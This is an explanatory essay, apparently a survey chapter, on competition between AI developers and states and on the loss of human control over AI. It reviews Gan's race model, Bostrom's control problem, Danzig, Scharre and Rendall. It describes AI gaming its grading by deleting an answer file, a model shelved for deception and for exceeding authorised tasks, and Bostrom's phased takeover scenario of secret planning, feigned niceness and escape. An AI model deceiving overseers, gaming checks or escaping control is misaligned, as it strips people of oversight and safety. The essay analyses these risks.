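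A catastrophe at any company wipes out what all three have at stake. The risk rises as AI becomes more capable, especially if capability jumps rapidly, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates over time. A company that slows down knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level. With Gan's figures, the added knowledge outweighs the added time, so delay lowers the risk.

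Gan calls the danger that one more month of delay removes the *value of a month*. Companies keep slowing down until this value falls to a certain hurdle. Under a common rule, which sets the same research share for everyone, the only cost of delay is that profits arrive later. That cost is the discount rate r, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent a month. When N companies race, the hurdle for each is:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

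The first term is higher than r because a company that slows down alone bears the full loss from its delay but makes only one of the N systems safer, which yields 1/N of the benefit. The second term comes from competition for the market, where κ (kappa) measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake. With κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle for three companies is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

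| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies, no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Even a share of 0.06 percent isn't a complete halt, because computing power doubles every six months in the example, so a slow company has far more of it at each later stage. Extra computing power also has diminishing returns, and a company that halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent finishes only about four months later.

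These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. Gan therefore assumes an 18-month race and calculates how a common rule would change it. If the risk in a race is 25 percent instead, a common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent, but the reduction is 21 percentage points rather than 69. If the risk is below about 12 percent, no value of κ fits the assumed race. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but expects the danger in a fast takeoff to be higher than these general estimates.

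The common rule also maximises the companies' own expected value. It leaves out everything other people would lose in a catastrophe, as well as the customers who would wait years longer for better AI.

Unlike the earlier race models, this one explicitly includes loss of control. Gan defines the catastrophe as a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI, and attributes it to misaligned systems, which can escape control more easily as they become more capable. This describes a sudden loss of control. Like the 2013 and 2019 models, Gan's model leaves out gradual loss, and it doesn't count danger after the takeoff period ends.

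### Why one company's restraint achieves little

In Gan's example, if only one of the three companies adopts the slow pace of the common rule, its two rivals reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Most of this reduction comes from the careful company's own system becoming safer, since the risk would have fallen to about 61 percent even if the rivals had not slowed at all.

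The careful company finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the market drops from one in three to about 1 percent. Although a catastrophe is less likely, the company's expected payoff falls by about a fifth. If all three companies promised to go slowly, each would gain by breaking the promise, so a voluntary pledge on speed would fail.

OpenAI's promise in the Charter would instead take a company out of the race and put its staff and computing power behind a rival. The nearest comparison in the model is a race between two companies, where the risk is 53 percent. That is a real improvement on 75 percent, but the two remaining companies are still racing.

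### What audits can change

The accord changes none of the terms in the racing hurdle. A month's lead is worth just as much to a company after an auditor confirms that it monitors its models properly. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, but could make it less dangerous at a given speed.

Companies would then offset some of the added safety by going faster. If every company raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, racing companies would put all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. Under a common rule, the same safety share would reduce it to 4 percent. Audits that made safety research a quarter more productive would reduce the risk from 75 to 63 percent at the old speed, but companies would accelerate and raise it to 66 percent. Stafford and colleagues found the same effect, risk compensation, in races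 between states.

The argument assumes that an audit never stops anything. But the accord requires companies to fix the problems their auditors find, which may take time, and a board committee could hold back an AI model until the problems are fixed. How often this happens will depend on the auditors' independence and the board's willingness to act, neither of which is included in the argument's own model.

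### Whether competition has lowered safety

Some of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits a race to the bottom. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, down from months. According to Duball, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In company emails, executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

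In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even with these limits, the policy allows the kind of response to rivals that drives a race to the bottom. It is compatible with the Charter, because the promise to stop competing applies to careful rivals rather than careless ones.

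A dispute in early 2026 showed that a company may lose government business by holding to its limits, but that customers can sometimes reward it, at least when the dispute is public and easy to understand. Desmarais recounts that Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted use of its AI for military purposes. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and OpenAI signed a military contract in its place. But some users boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude, and by April Anthropic's valuation had reached 800 billion dollars, level with OpenAI's.

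The best evidence that OpenAI cares about more than speed is its decision not to release a model. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised.

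OpenAI also ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. Curry (2026) observes in *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* that this may have left more room for Anthropic to sell shares to the public. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

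It is hard to know how much of this behaviour is due to competition. Testing may have become shorter partly because evaluators had better tools, and executives who hurry a test may be responding to investors or to their own optimism. The caution of autumn 2026 also followed embarrassing security failures. Duball reports that, at the time, OpenAI faced a class action over the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic was warning investors of unpredictable legal claims. Askell and colleagues would expect companies to take more care when they might have to pay for the damage.

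The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra also does not contradict Gan's model, in which the danger comes from the pace of research, not the launch date. A company can withhold a model from the public while its researchers use it, or what they learned from it, to build the next one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

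## Bostrom on racing and the control problem, 2014 to 2018

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a race to build advanced AI could leave developers too little time to make a superintelligent system safe, and that the first unsafe one might take power from everyone, including the people who built it. Since 2004 he had also written about a slower danger, in which competition destroys what people value even if every machine works as intended. He mostly discussed the two dangers separately. He linked them most clearly in a 2017 paper on whether AI developers should share their research.

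### The control problem

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) defines the control problem as how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. It distinguishes this from the *political problem*, which is how to get the people and institutions that such systems empower to use them for the common good.

Engineers usually learn from failures, but they might not get a second chance if a superintelligence fails. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, divides his takeover scenario into four phases. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that helps to improve itself. Second, the AI becomes the main contributor to its own improvement, and an intelligence explosion follows. Third, it makes long-term plans in secret, pretends to be nice, and escapes human control if it needs to. Fourth, it carries out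 its plan openly. By this point it may have several "superpowers", abilities that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined.

Whether anyone could stop the leading project depends partly on how far behind the other projects are. Suppose the second project is three months behind. If the leader's system goes from human level to superintelligence in three weeks, it will finish before the rival's system has started, but if the change takes ten years, the two systems will go through it almost together. Bostrom thought a fast change would probably give the first project a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world.

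### Why a leader would spend less on control

In Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a race begins when one project fears that another will overtake it. The rival does not have to be close, or even exist. His example is the atomic bomb, which the Allies would probably have built more slowly if they had known how far Germany was from having one.

The prospect of a decisive lead makes second place in this race look disastrous, so every project has a reason to hurry and to devote less to the control problem. But a project that is already far enough ahead can use part of its lead to work on control and still finish first.

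Bostrom illustrated this with a version of the 2013 race model and wrote that competition might drive each team to take only minimal precautions. *Superintelligence 28*, the reading group's guide to this part of the book, objects that a team would often take more than minimal precautions, because a team that spends nothing on safety is racing to take over a world that will be worth nothing. The 2013 formulas mostly support the objection. When teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety falls to zero only if the runner-up is exactly as capable.

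The guide also reproduces a criticism by Miles Brundage, who later co-wrote OpenAI's paper on cooperation. Brundage doubted that safety and capability are separate in practice. Customers may prefer to buy from ethical companies, and a system designed to work closely with people may have to be safe to be useful, so a self-interested company might invest heavily in safety. The argument is strongest for faults that customers notice. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the system behaves well until it is too strong to stop, so customers would not notice a fault before then.

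### When the accident is the loss of control

In the race models of 2013 and 2019, a disaster destroys whatever the competitors hoped to win, whereas in Bostrom's book the machine ends up with it. The book argues that the first superintelligent system brings a decisive strategic advantage. Its makers hold that power if the system does what they intend, and otherwise the system holds it. A safety failure therefore also means that humanity loses control. Racing makes this failure more likely because it takes time and money away from the control problem.

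Rendall and colleagues make the same point in the language of international relations. A state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could replace the anarchy among states with a hierarchy, but if the system escaped human control, the system might be at the top of that hierarchy. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, cites Bostrom's book on the risk that superhuman systems not fully aligned with human values could lead to extinction, and adds that this risk is probably much greater if laboratories and countries are racing.

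An accident amounts to a loss of control only if one system gets so far ahead that nothing else can restrain it. If the transition is slow and several systems are similarly capable, a failure in one might be an ordinary accident, however damaging. Much of the disagreement about Bostrom's account is therefore about how quickly AI will improve once it can do AI research.

### The case for collaboration

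Bostrom's remedy was for the competitors to work together. He expected this to slow progress, leave more resources for safety, help teams share ideas about control, reduce the damage from conflict between them, and spread the benefits more fairly.

The parties might also give up less by sharing than they expect. If superintelligence made the world a million times richer, someone who owned a thousandth of it would have a thousand times the wealth of the whole world today. Few people would risk that share for a chance at the rest. Bostrom noted that this reasoning weakens if wealth can buy extra years of life, because people might then go on wanting more.

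Bostrom thought collaboration should start early, while nobody knows who stands to gain most from it, but few people consider the project important at that stage. He therefore proposed the *common good principle*, which developers could endorse at once: superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A company could apply it by signing something like the windfall clause that O'Keefe and colleagues later proposed. One member of the reading group objected in *Superintelligence 28* that everyone would support such a principle until they gained an advantage, and that only projects tied together from early on would keep to it.

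A joint international project would also need almost impossibly strict security, perhaps including near-complete isolation from the world. Brundage replied that a highly secretive project makes less sense if building advanced AI is a long, gradual effort.

### Competition in which nothing malfunctions

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) examined how the world might end in a "whimper", with life growing steadily more complex and productive while everything people care about disappears. Solving the control problem would not prevent such disasters. He set aside the ways the world might end in a "bang", including a self-improving AI with badly chosen goals.

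Bostrom's scenarios mainly involve *uploads*, human minds that run on computers after detailed brain scans. In one scenario, uploads buy mental skills from outside suppliers to save effort. An upload rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module to express its thoughts, and eventually an executive module to run its life according to the upload's goals. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out. If the combinations of modules that replace the uploads are not conscious, the result is a society of great wealth and technical brilliance with "nobody there to benefit from it".

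In another scenario, the workers remain conscious but have given up humour, love, art and friendship, because minds that work without a break do better. Uploads could also be copied, so their population might double within days, far faster than any economy can grow, and average income would fall until most could barely afford to keep running.

Bostrom points out that this can be a disaster even if nobody dies or loses property. Suppose minds who value leisure own half the world's wealth and increase their holdings by 2 percent a year, while minds who only work increase theirs by 3 percent. After 500 years, the first group is about 20,000 times richer than before, but its share of the world's wealth has fallen from 50 percent to less than 1 percent. The second group controls the rest, including resources that the first might have used for something worthwhile.

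The process resembles a race to the bottom on safety, except that countries sacrifice leisure and conscious experience rather than precautions. A country that protected them would produce less than its rivals and fall behind. Bostrom adds that countries might abandon such activities before any rival overtook them, because they could foresee being overtaken.

A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise the kinds of minds people value, but only within its own borders. Private spending would not be enough either. A million people may all want conscious, playful minds to survive, but each would spend their money on something else, knowing that their own contribution would make almost no difference. Bostrom concluded that if evolution was heading this way, only a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could change its course. A singleton might be a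 democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a moral code with the means to enforce itself. He acknowledged that it would increase other risks, such as permanent global oppression.

Bostrom meant these scenarios to undermine confidence that evolution naturally leads somewhere good, not to predict what would happen. He considered whether art and play might survive as displays of ability, like a peacock's tail, but suspected that advanced minds would find it more efficient to have an auditor certify their abilities. He also thought that some of the minds he wanted to protect might join the winning side in a war for resources and bargain for permanent security.

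Ten years later, he returned to these ideas in the chapter of *Superintelligence* on *multipolar* scenarios, in which no single power takes over. He compared human workers to horses, which lost most of their jobs to engines. Even if every machine obeyed its owner, machines that can do any job cheaply would push human wages below what people need to live on, and competition might again favour minds that experience nothing.

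### Openness and the option to pause

In 2017 Bostrom considered whether AI developers should publish their work. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had said that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to empower as many people as possible to have it. Bostrom agreed that openness would make it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself, but he worried about its effect on the last stage of the race.

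Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean releasing code and publishing algorithms and ideas as soon as practical. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front.

A model in one of his footnotes helps to explain why secrecy favours large teams. Suppose that building AI requires k key ideas, and that each researcher finds any one of them at a rate of r per year. The probability that a team of n researchers has found a particular idea after y years is 1 − exp(−rny), and the probability that it has found all of them is that number raised to the power k. If ry is 0.1, a lone researcher has a 9.5 percent chance of finding a particular idea, and a team of ten has a 63 percent chance. If AI requires three ideas and nobody shares any, the team is 293 times as likely as the lone researcher to build it. If others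 have already published two of the three, the team is less than seven times as likely. Openness therefore gives small teams a realistic chance, though it helps them less if computing power limits everyone's progress.

Developers may be unable to build or install part of the control mechanism until the rest of the system is nearly finished. Bostrom gives the example of a control method that takes six months to design, build and test after the AI is otherwise fully functional. In a crowded field, a careful team that takes those six months may lose its lead to a less careful one, and with it any influence over what happens next.

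A leader in a close race also loses the option of accepting a weaker system for the sake of safety. A safe AI might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, for example, or its makers might have to restrict what it can do. A leader who was far ahead could accept these limits until someone found a better control method.

A field with more teams is also more likely to include a reckless one, as in the evolutionary model of Han and colleagues. Bostrom expected that the more teams there were, the harder it would be for all of them to agree on restraint.

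Gan found the opposite in 2026 for an ideal case in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. In that case, no laboratory can get ahead, so all of them slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real laboratories, however, publish late and keep some research private.

Bostrom's advice depended on what developers shared and when. He thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good, provided it did not reveal too much else. Developers can deceive themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, which are easier to test, so outside critics may do more for safety than for capability. He also favoured openness about goals, because a team that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to rush. In the terms of the 2013 model, this lowers enmity.

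Bostrom was less worried about developers who published code long before AI became dangerous, since most of it would have spread by the critical stage anyway. They could become secretive later. But if a developer can change its mind, its early openness is not a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and one of the main arguments for openness was that it would be such a promise.

### Where the two dangers meet

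The 2017 paper also connects racing to the slower danger. Bostrom argued that openness would make the race closer and therefore make a singleton less likely. Many independent powers might then have advanced AI, and he feared they would be unable to stop one another from releasing a weapon that is cheap to build and very hard to defend against. They might also be unable to stop employers from copying digital workers until each one earned only enough to pay for its electricity and hardware. A country that passed laws to protect these workers could lose the business to a more permissive one, much as New York lost company registrations to New Jersey.

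Close competition can therefore reduce the time available to solve the control problem before superintelligence arrives, and may afterwards leave the world too divided for anyone to influence where it is going.

Bostrom was unconvinced by the hope that a world with many AIs would be safer from a takeover because the other systems could restrain any that went wrong. Having many modern humans in competition with one another did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet with them. Systems built from the same published code might share the same flaw, and even simple trading programs can interact disastrously, as they did in the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010. He also doubted that a balance of power between AIs would last without a state strong enough to enforce the law. People might end up like the small principalities of 17th-century Europe, seeking the protection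 of whichever great power seemed likely to win.

A single sentence in the paper connects the two dangers more closely. If safe AI will always be less efficient than unsafe AI, however much research people do, a careful developer could win the race and still lose later to someone who launched a more efficient system. Bostrom wrote that the winner might have to use its lead to bring about enough global coordination to stop anyone from launching such systems, or to keep them from outcompeting the better ones. In this case the race on safety would never end, and competition would wear away safety as it wears away leisure in the 2004 essay. But Bostrom's main worry about racing was still that the leader would be unable to stop and finish the control work.

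Bostrom argued that whether a close race is bad overall depends on whose interests count. If future generations count as much as people alive today, the added risk to humanity's survival makes a close race look harmful. People who care mainly about those now living have more reason to favour a close race, because it could spread the benefits more widely. A small share of a vast fortune may be worth nearly as much to one person as a large share, and far more than nothing.

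In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016, revised 2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn turned these concerns into policy aims. They wanted researchers to develop control techniques that work without excessive cost, delay or loss of performance. Such techniques would make a race much less dangerous, because the leader would not have to pause or accept a weaker system. They also wanted the world to be able to form a singleton, or stabilise itself in some other way, if nothing less would prevent a catastrophic failure of coordination. That aim would still matter if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted, because owners could use their systems to compete destructively with one another. Dafoe listed one form of this danger, value erosion, in his 2018 agenda.

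## Warnings about rivalry between states, 2018 and 2019

Bostrom wrote about a race to build superintelligence. By 2017 governments were also competing over existing AI. China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that the leader in AI would rule the world. The Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worried about what such talk might lead to. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, warned that armed forces would lose control of their new technologies. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, feared that armed forces would field unsafe systems because they thought their rivals were ahead.

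### The danger in talk, in racing and in winning

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) accepted that the language of a race reflected real changes. Companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers, and states were announcing ambitious plans. But they warned that talk of a race, an actual race, and one side winning each bring different dangers.

Talk of an AI race can do harm even if nobody is racing. Working out how AI could benefit a whole society takes long discussion among many groups, but people who believe they are in a race look for quick wins instead. They may also see anyone who raises doubts as helping the other side. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines that draws on the Cambridge paper, warns that developers who believe they are in a race see ethical considerations as impediments and drop them.

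An actual race gives competitors a reason to cut corners on safety, as in the 2013 model, and on governance. For example, a government might deploy a surveillance system that works perfectly but has had no legal review. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought a race could also increase the risk of conflict.

If someone wins the race, the danger is concentrated power. The winner would have far more control than anyone has now, and everyone else would have less, even if no machine malfunctioned or escaped. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh doubted that most of the groups that might gain an overwhelming technological advantage would use it responsibly.

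### How talk could start a race

A government that hears its rival is racing may speed up, and the rival may then take this as proof that it was right to hurry. One example from Emery-Xu and colleagues is the American rush to build missiles in the late 1950s, which began with a false belief about Soviet strength.

Whether talk can have this effect depends on what the competitors want. In the example with a two-thirds threshold for trust, based on Askell and colleagues' table, hostile talk that lowered a company's trust in its rival from 80 to 50 percent would end its cooperation, even though the rival's plans had not changed. Alder and Birch, by contrast, would cut their testing whatever they heard. If states are like Alder and Birch, softer language will achieve little until something changes the payoffs.

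Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that states are in the first situation. They concede that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and add that a state can influence its opponent's decision through deterrence and cooperation.

Talk of a race also affects domestic arguments. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects examples. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the US Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 opponents of a Californian bill requiring safety tests before powerful models were released warned that it would let China take the lead. In 2025 a participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that the American government's new plan, which opened by declaring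 a race for global dominance, made it harder for people in China to argue for safeguards. These examples show people using the race as an argument against precautions, but not how often the argument succeeded.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to help find other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. But some of the language of racing had come from researchers who were worried about a race. Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" to explain why a race to superintelligence would be dangerous. According to Transformer, after the release of ChatGPT the idea became popular in American policy circles, where people used it to argue for stopping China from reaching superintelligence first.

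### What Danzig meant by losing control

Danzig wrote *Technology Roulette: Managing Loss of Control as Many Militaries Pursue Technological Superiority* (2018) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The report covers synthetic biology and autonomous systems as well as AI, and its main claim is that superiority does not amount to security.

Danzig predicted that the American national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates", many times and in many ways. He expected accidents, sabotage and *emergent effects*, which arise when complex systems interact in ways that nobody planned. Any of these could escalate a conflict. For example, if two countries automated their cyber defences, each system might treat the other's countermeasures as a new attack. The two governments could then end up in a crisis that neither chose, even though both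 systems were following their instructions.

In this account, the operators of particular systems and the institutions behind them lose control. This can happen even if the systems have no goals of their own, and people remain in charge of the world, though perhaps a badly damaged one. Danzig expected the armed forces to suffer losses of control, and he wanted them to prepare to recover.

Unlike the race models, Danzig's account of why competition increases the danger does not require the leader to lower its standards. New military technologies almost always spread soon after their invention, and they reach countries that spend less on safety and have less ambitious standards. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of systems. Ten systems that can all affect one another form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190. The United States could therefore test its own weapons thoroughly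 and still face a growing risk.

Danzig accepted that military superiority helps to deter attacks, but the threat of retaliation cannot deter accidents. He expected progress towards superiority to increase the risk of losing control, and he saw no reliable way to estimate that risk or keep it from growing.

### Planning for accidents

Officials often promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person makes the final decision to use lethal force. Danzig thought this safeguard had little value and was becoming less useful. Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018) summarises the argument as being that it is probably too late by the time a decision reaches the operator. If software picks a target from more data than anyone could read, and the operator has ten seconds to approve it, the operator can do little except trust the software.

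Danzig wanted the armed forces to shift some of their effort from preparing for attacks to preparing for accidents. He also wanted engineers to design systems from the start to fail less destructively and recover more easily, because regaining control of a technology once people depend on it is extremely expensive and perhaps impossible. His example was the insecurity of the world's computer networks.

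Danzig's most demanding proposal was for the United States to help its opponents keep control of their own systems. A virus that escapes from a foreign laboratory can kill Americans, and an AI system that goes wrong may do damage far beyond the country that built it, so even a selfish country has a reason to make its rivals more careful. He suggested agreed systems for reporting accidents, shared controls, joint contingency plans, norms and treaties. His model was the protection of nuclear weapons, which ranges from physical locks to arms control, although Breaking Defense notes that nuclear weapons were easy to contain compared with AI and genetic engineering.

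Danzig recognised why the United States seeks superiority, and with these proposals he tried to limit the side effects without requiring it to stop.

### Unsafe weapons and the fear of falling behind

Scharre, who directed the technology and national security programme at CNAS, hosted the launch of Danzig's report in 2018. His 2019 Foreign Affairs essay, *Killer Apps*, puts more weight on states lowering their own standards because they fear one another, a process that Danzig's argument does not depend on.

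Scharre argued that the rush to deploy unsafe AI systems was a greater danger to each country than falling behind. Suppose a government develops an AI system that can break into enemy computer networks without detection. The first state to use such a system would gain a great advantage. If the government worries that an adversary is building something similar, it may cut testing short and deploy early, even if the adversary's system does not exist.

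Cutting tests is especially tempting with AI because testing it often takes even more time and money than testing traditional military hardware. It is also especially risky. Even ordinary software fails in ways its makers don't expect. The first time F-22 fighters flew across the International Date Line, a computer failure almost left a group of them stranded over the ocean. Systems that learn from data can fail in stranger ways. Researchers made a plastic turtle that an object-recognition system mistook for a rifle, and an enemy might use a similar trick to make a hospital look like an airfield.

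*Killer Apps* warns of a disaster in which a faulty weapon or cyberattack harms everyone involved, including the country that launched it. Scharre dismissed the fear of a robot uprising and wrote that "the real threat will come from humans." Yet some of his examples of unreliable AI resemble those that other writers use to explain misalignment. One program learned to pause a game of Tetris just before it lost. Another got a perfect score by deleting the file of correct answers used to grade it. Scharre took these as evidence that learning systems often behave in unexpected ways. Rendall and colleagues cite similar behaviour in much more capable systems, some of which knowingly break rules to obtain rewards, as a reason to fear losing control altogether.

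Scharre recommended more money for safety research, teams that attack a system before its release to find its weaknesses, and less talk of an arms race. He also wanted the United States to discuss with China and Russia whether some uses of AI carried unacceptable risks of "escalation or loss of control".

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shares the worry about untested military AI but observes that bureaucracy and the difficulty of testing may slow its adoption. Slow procurement gives some protection against haste, though a frightened government can waive its own rules.

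### Whether "arms race" is the right name

Scharre later argued against the term "arms race" himself. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) he used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires abnormally fast growth in rival states' military spending, caused by the competition between them. Military spending on AI was far too small to qualify. The Pentagon's request for AI grew from about 800 million dollars in 2021 to 1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. That is growth of about 31 percent a year, but the request remained well under 1 percent of the defence budget.

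Most benefits of AI are civilian, such as higher productivity and better health care, and a country can enjoy them without making its neighbours less safe. In the 2019 talk *AGI: Racing and cooperating*, Ó hÉigeartaigh described many competitions, including those for researchers, business applications, emerging markets and military uses. A country can lead in one and trail in another. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, objects that the word "race" implies a finish line and a decisive win for whoever crosses it first.

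Scharre replied that competition in military AI is dangerous even if it is not an arms race. It could speed up warfare until people lost control over it, and states that believed they were in a race could cut testing even if they were mistaken. The first danger goes beyond *Killer Apps*, because a weapon that works exactly as designed can still act too quickly for anyone to supervise.

Some critics dispute that speed is an advantage at all. An article in Lawfare argues that AI products have few of the network effects that would let the first company keep its market, while framing AI as a race encourages shortcuts. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor. If so, the competitors are making a mistake, and each would do better to slow down whatever the others did. That would be easier to solve than a true collective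 action problem, because better information might be enough.

In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster progress towards AGI could make relations between states more stable. The volume's contributors disagree about whether the greatest risks come from the uncertain period before AGI or from the race itself, and a faster race would at least shorten that period. Brundage argues in the same volume that unbridled competition invites disaster. Kreps's argument concerns stability between states, but a shorter wait for AGI would also leave less time to solve the control problem.

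### A race that China may not be running

Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 paper with Cave warned that talk of an AI race might create one. In *The most dangerous fiction*, a chapter in a 2026 book on the AI revolution, he argued that such talk had gone far beyond the facts and might still create a race. He concluded that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence, and to lasting dominance, was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

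China's main plan for AI does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to a Transformer article based on research its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. The plan concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The government has also made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. An article in The Wire China likewise found no sign of major investment in a Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project.

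There is some evidence that China is racing to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it, and China's latest five-year plan says the country will explore ways to develop general AI. A secret project would also leave few public traces. Rendall and colleagues claim only that China is not obviously racing, at least in public. They also doubt that the American government has consistently raced, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

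Even if China is not racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI companies are still competing with one another. Ó hÉigeartaigh makes this distinction in the title of *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. The pressure on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to skimp on safety does not depend on the Chinese government's intentions. But the claim that China is racing may increase that pressure by giving companies an argument against regulation that would restrain all of them.

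### Losing control as a third danger

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues argued that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers. It might lose the race, or it might provoke a war, because a state that saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage could strike first. Humanity might also lose control of AI, in which case it would not matter which country had been ahead.

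Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had already given a similar list, with damage to liberal democracy instead of being overtaken. They argued that the case for racing undermines itself. It assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. If both are true, a rival would have strong reason to stop the leader by force, and a system that powerful would be extremely dangerous if it escaped control.

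To explain why a government would accept such a risk, Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think this way might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. The payoffs in the 2013 model give the same result. A state prefers a certain win with a risk of disaster d to a rival's safe victory whenever d is less than its enmity e. It would accept a risk of up to 20 percent if its enmity were 0.2, and up to 90 percent if it were 0.9.

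The best-known argument for racing also starts from the danger of misalignment. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should build a healthy lead over China so that it could use part of that lead to make superintelligence safe. The 2013 model offers some support, since a leader who is further ahead can take more precautions without being overtaken. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the United States reached its goal, and that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead for safety, because it has shown little concern about alignment. This last objection seems the most damaging, because a lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to give some of it up.

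The political scientist James Fearon questions whether anyone can usefully define superintelligence, since it is supposed to be something people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it gives little indication of how large the danger is. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

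### Danzig's loss of control and the 2026 version

Danzig and a 2026 paper by Rendall and colleagues both argue that competition between states can lead to a loss of control, but they mean different things by it. Danzig describes operators losing control of a weapon, a virus or a network, which may happen again the following year. The loss in the 2026 paper is of humanity's control over its future, perhaps permanently, to systems far more intelligent than people.

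The causes also differ. Danzig blamed complexity, bad luck and human saboteurs, while Rendall and colleagues mainly feared a system that has the wrong goals and resists correction. They described a possible arms race between people and machines, in which people fear that an AI is about to gain the advantage, the AI expects them to shut it down, and each side has a reason to strike first. Danzig's plans for coping and recovery would be of little use after a takeover, because the system would work to prevent recovery.

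The two accounts are most alike in their remedies. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They propose sharing solutions to alignment for the same reason Danzig proposed shared controls, which is that no state benefits when its rival loses control. The comparison is limited because the United States had a working lock to share, but nobody yet has a reliable method of aligning a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues therefore also want the United States and China to do the research together, starting by including Chinese experts in existing international forums on AI safety.

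In their account, some dangers would remain even if a method succeeded. They expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests, and they think systems that don't prioritize gaining power will lose influence to those that do. They add that this could threaten catastrophe even if the systems are aligned. Danzig's warning about accidents and Scharre's about untested weapons do not cover this possibility.

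## Dafoe's 2018 research agenda

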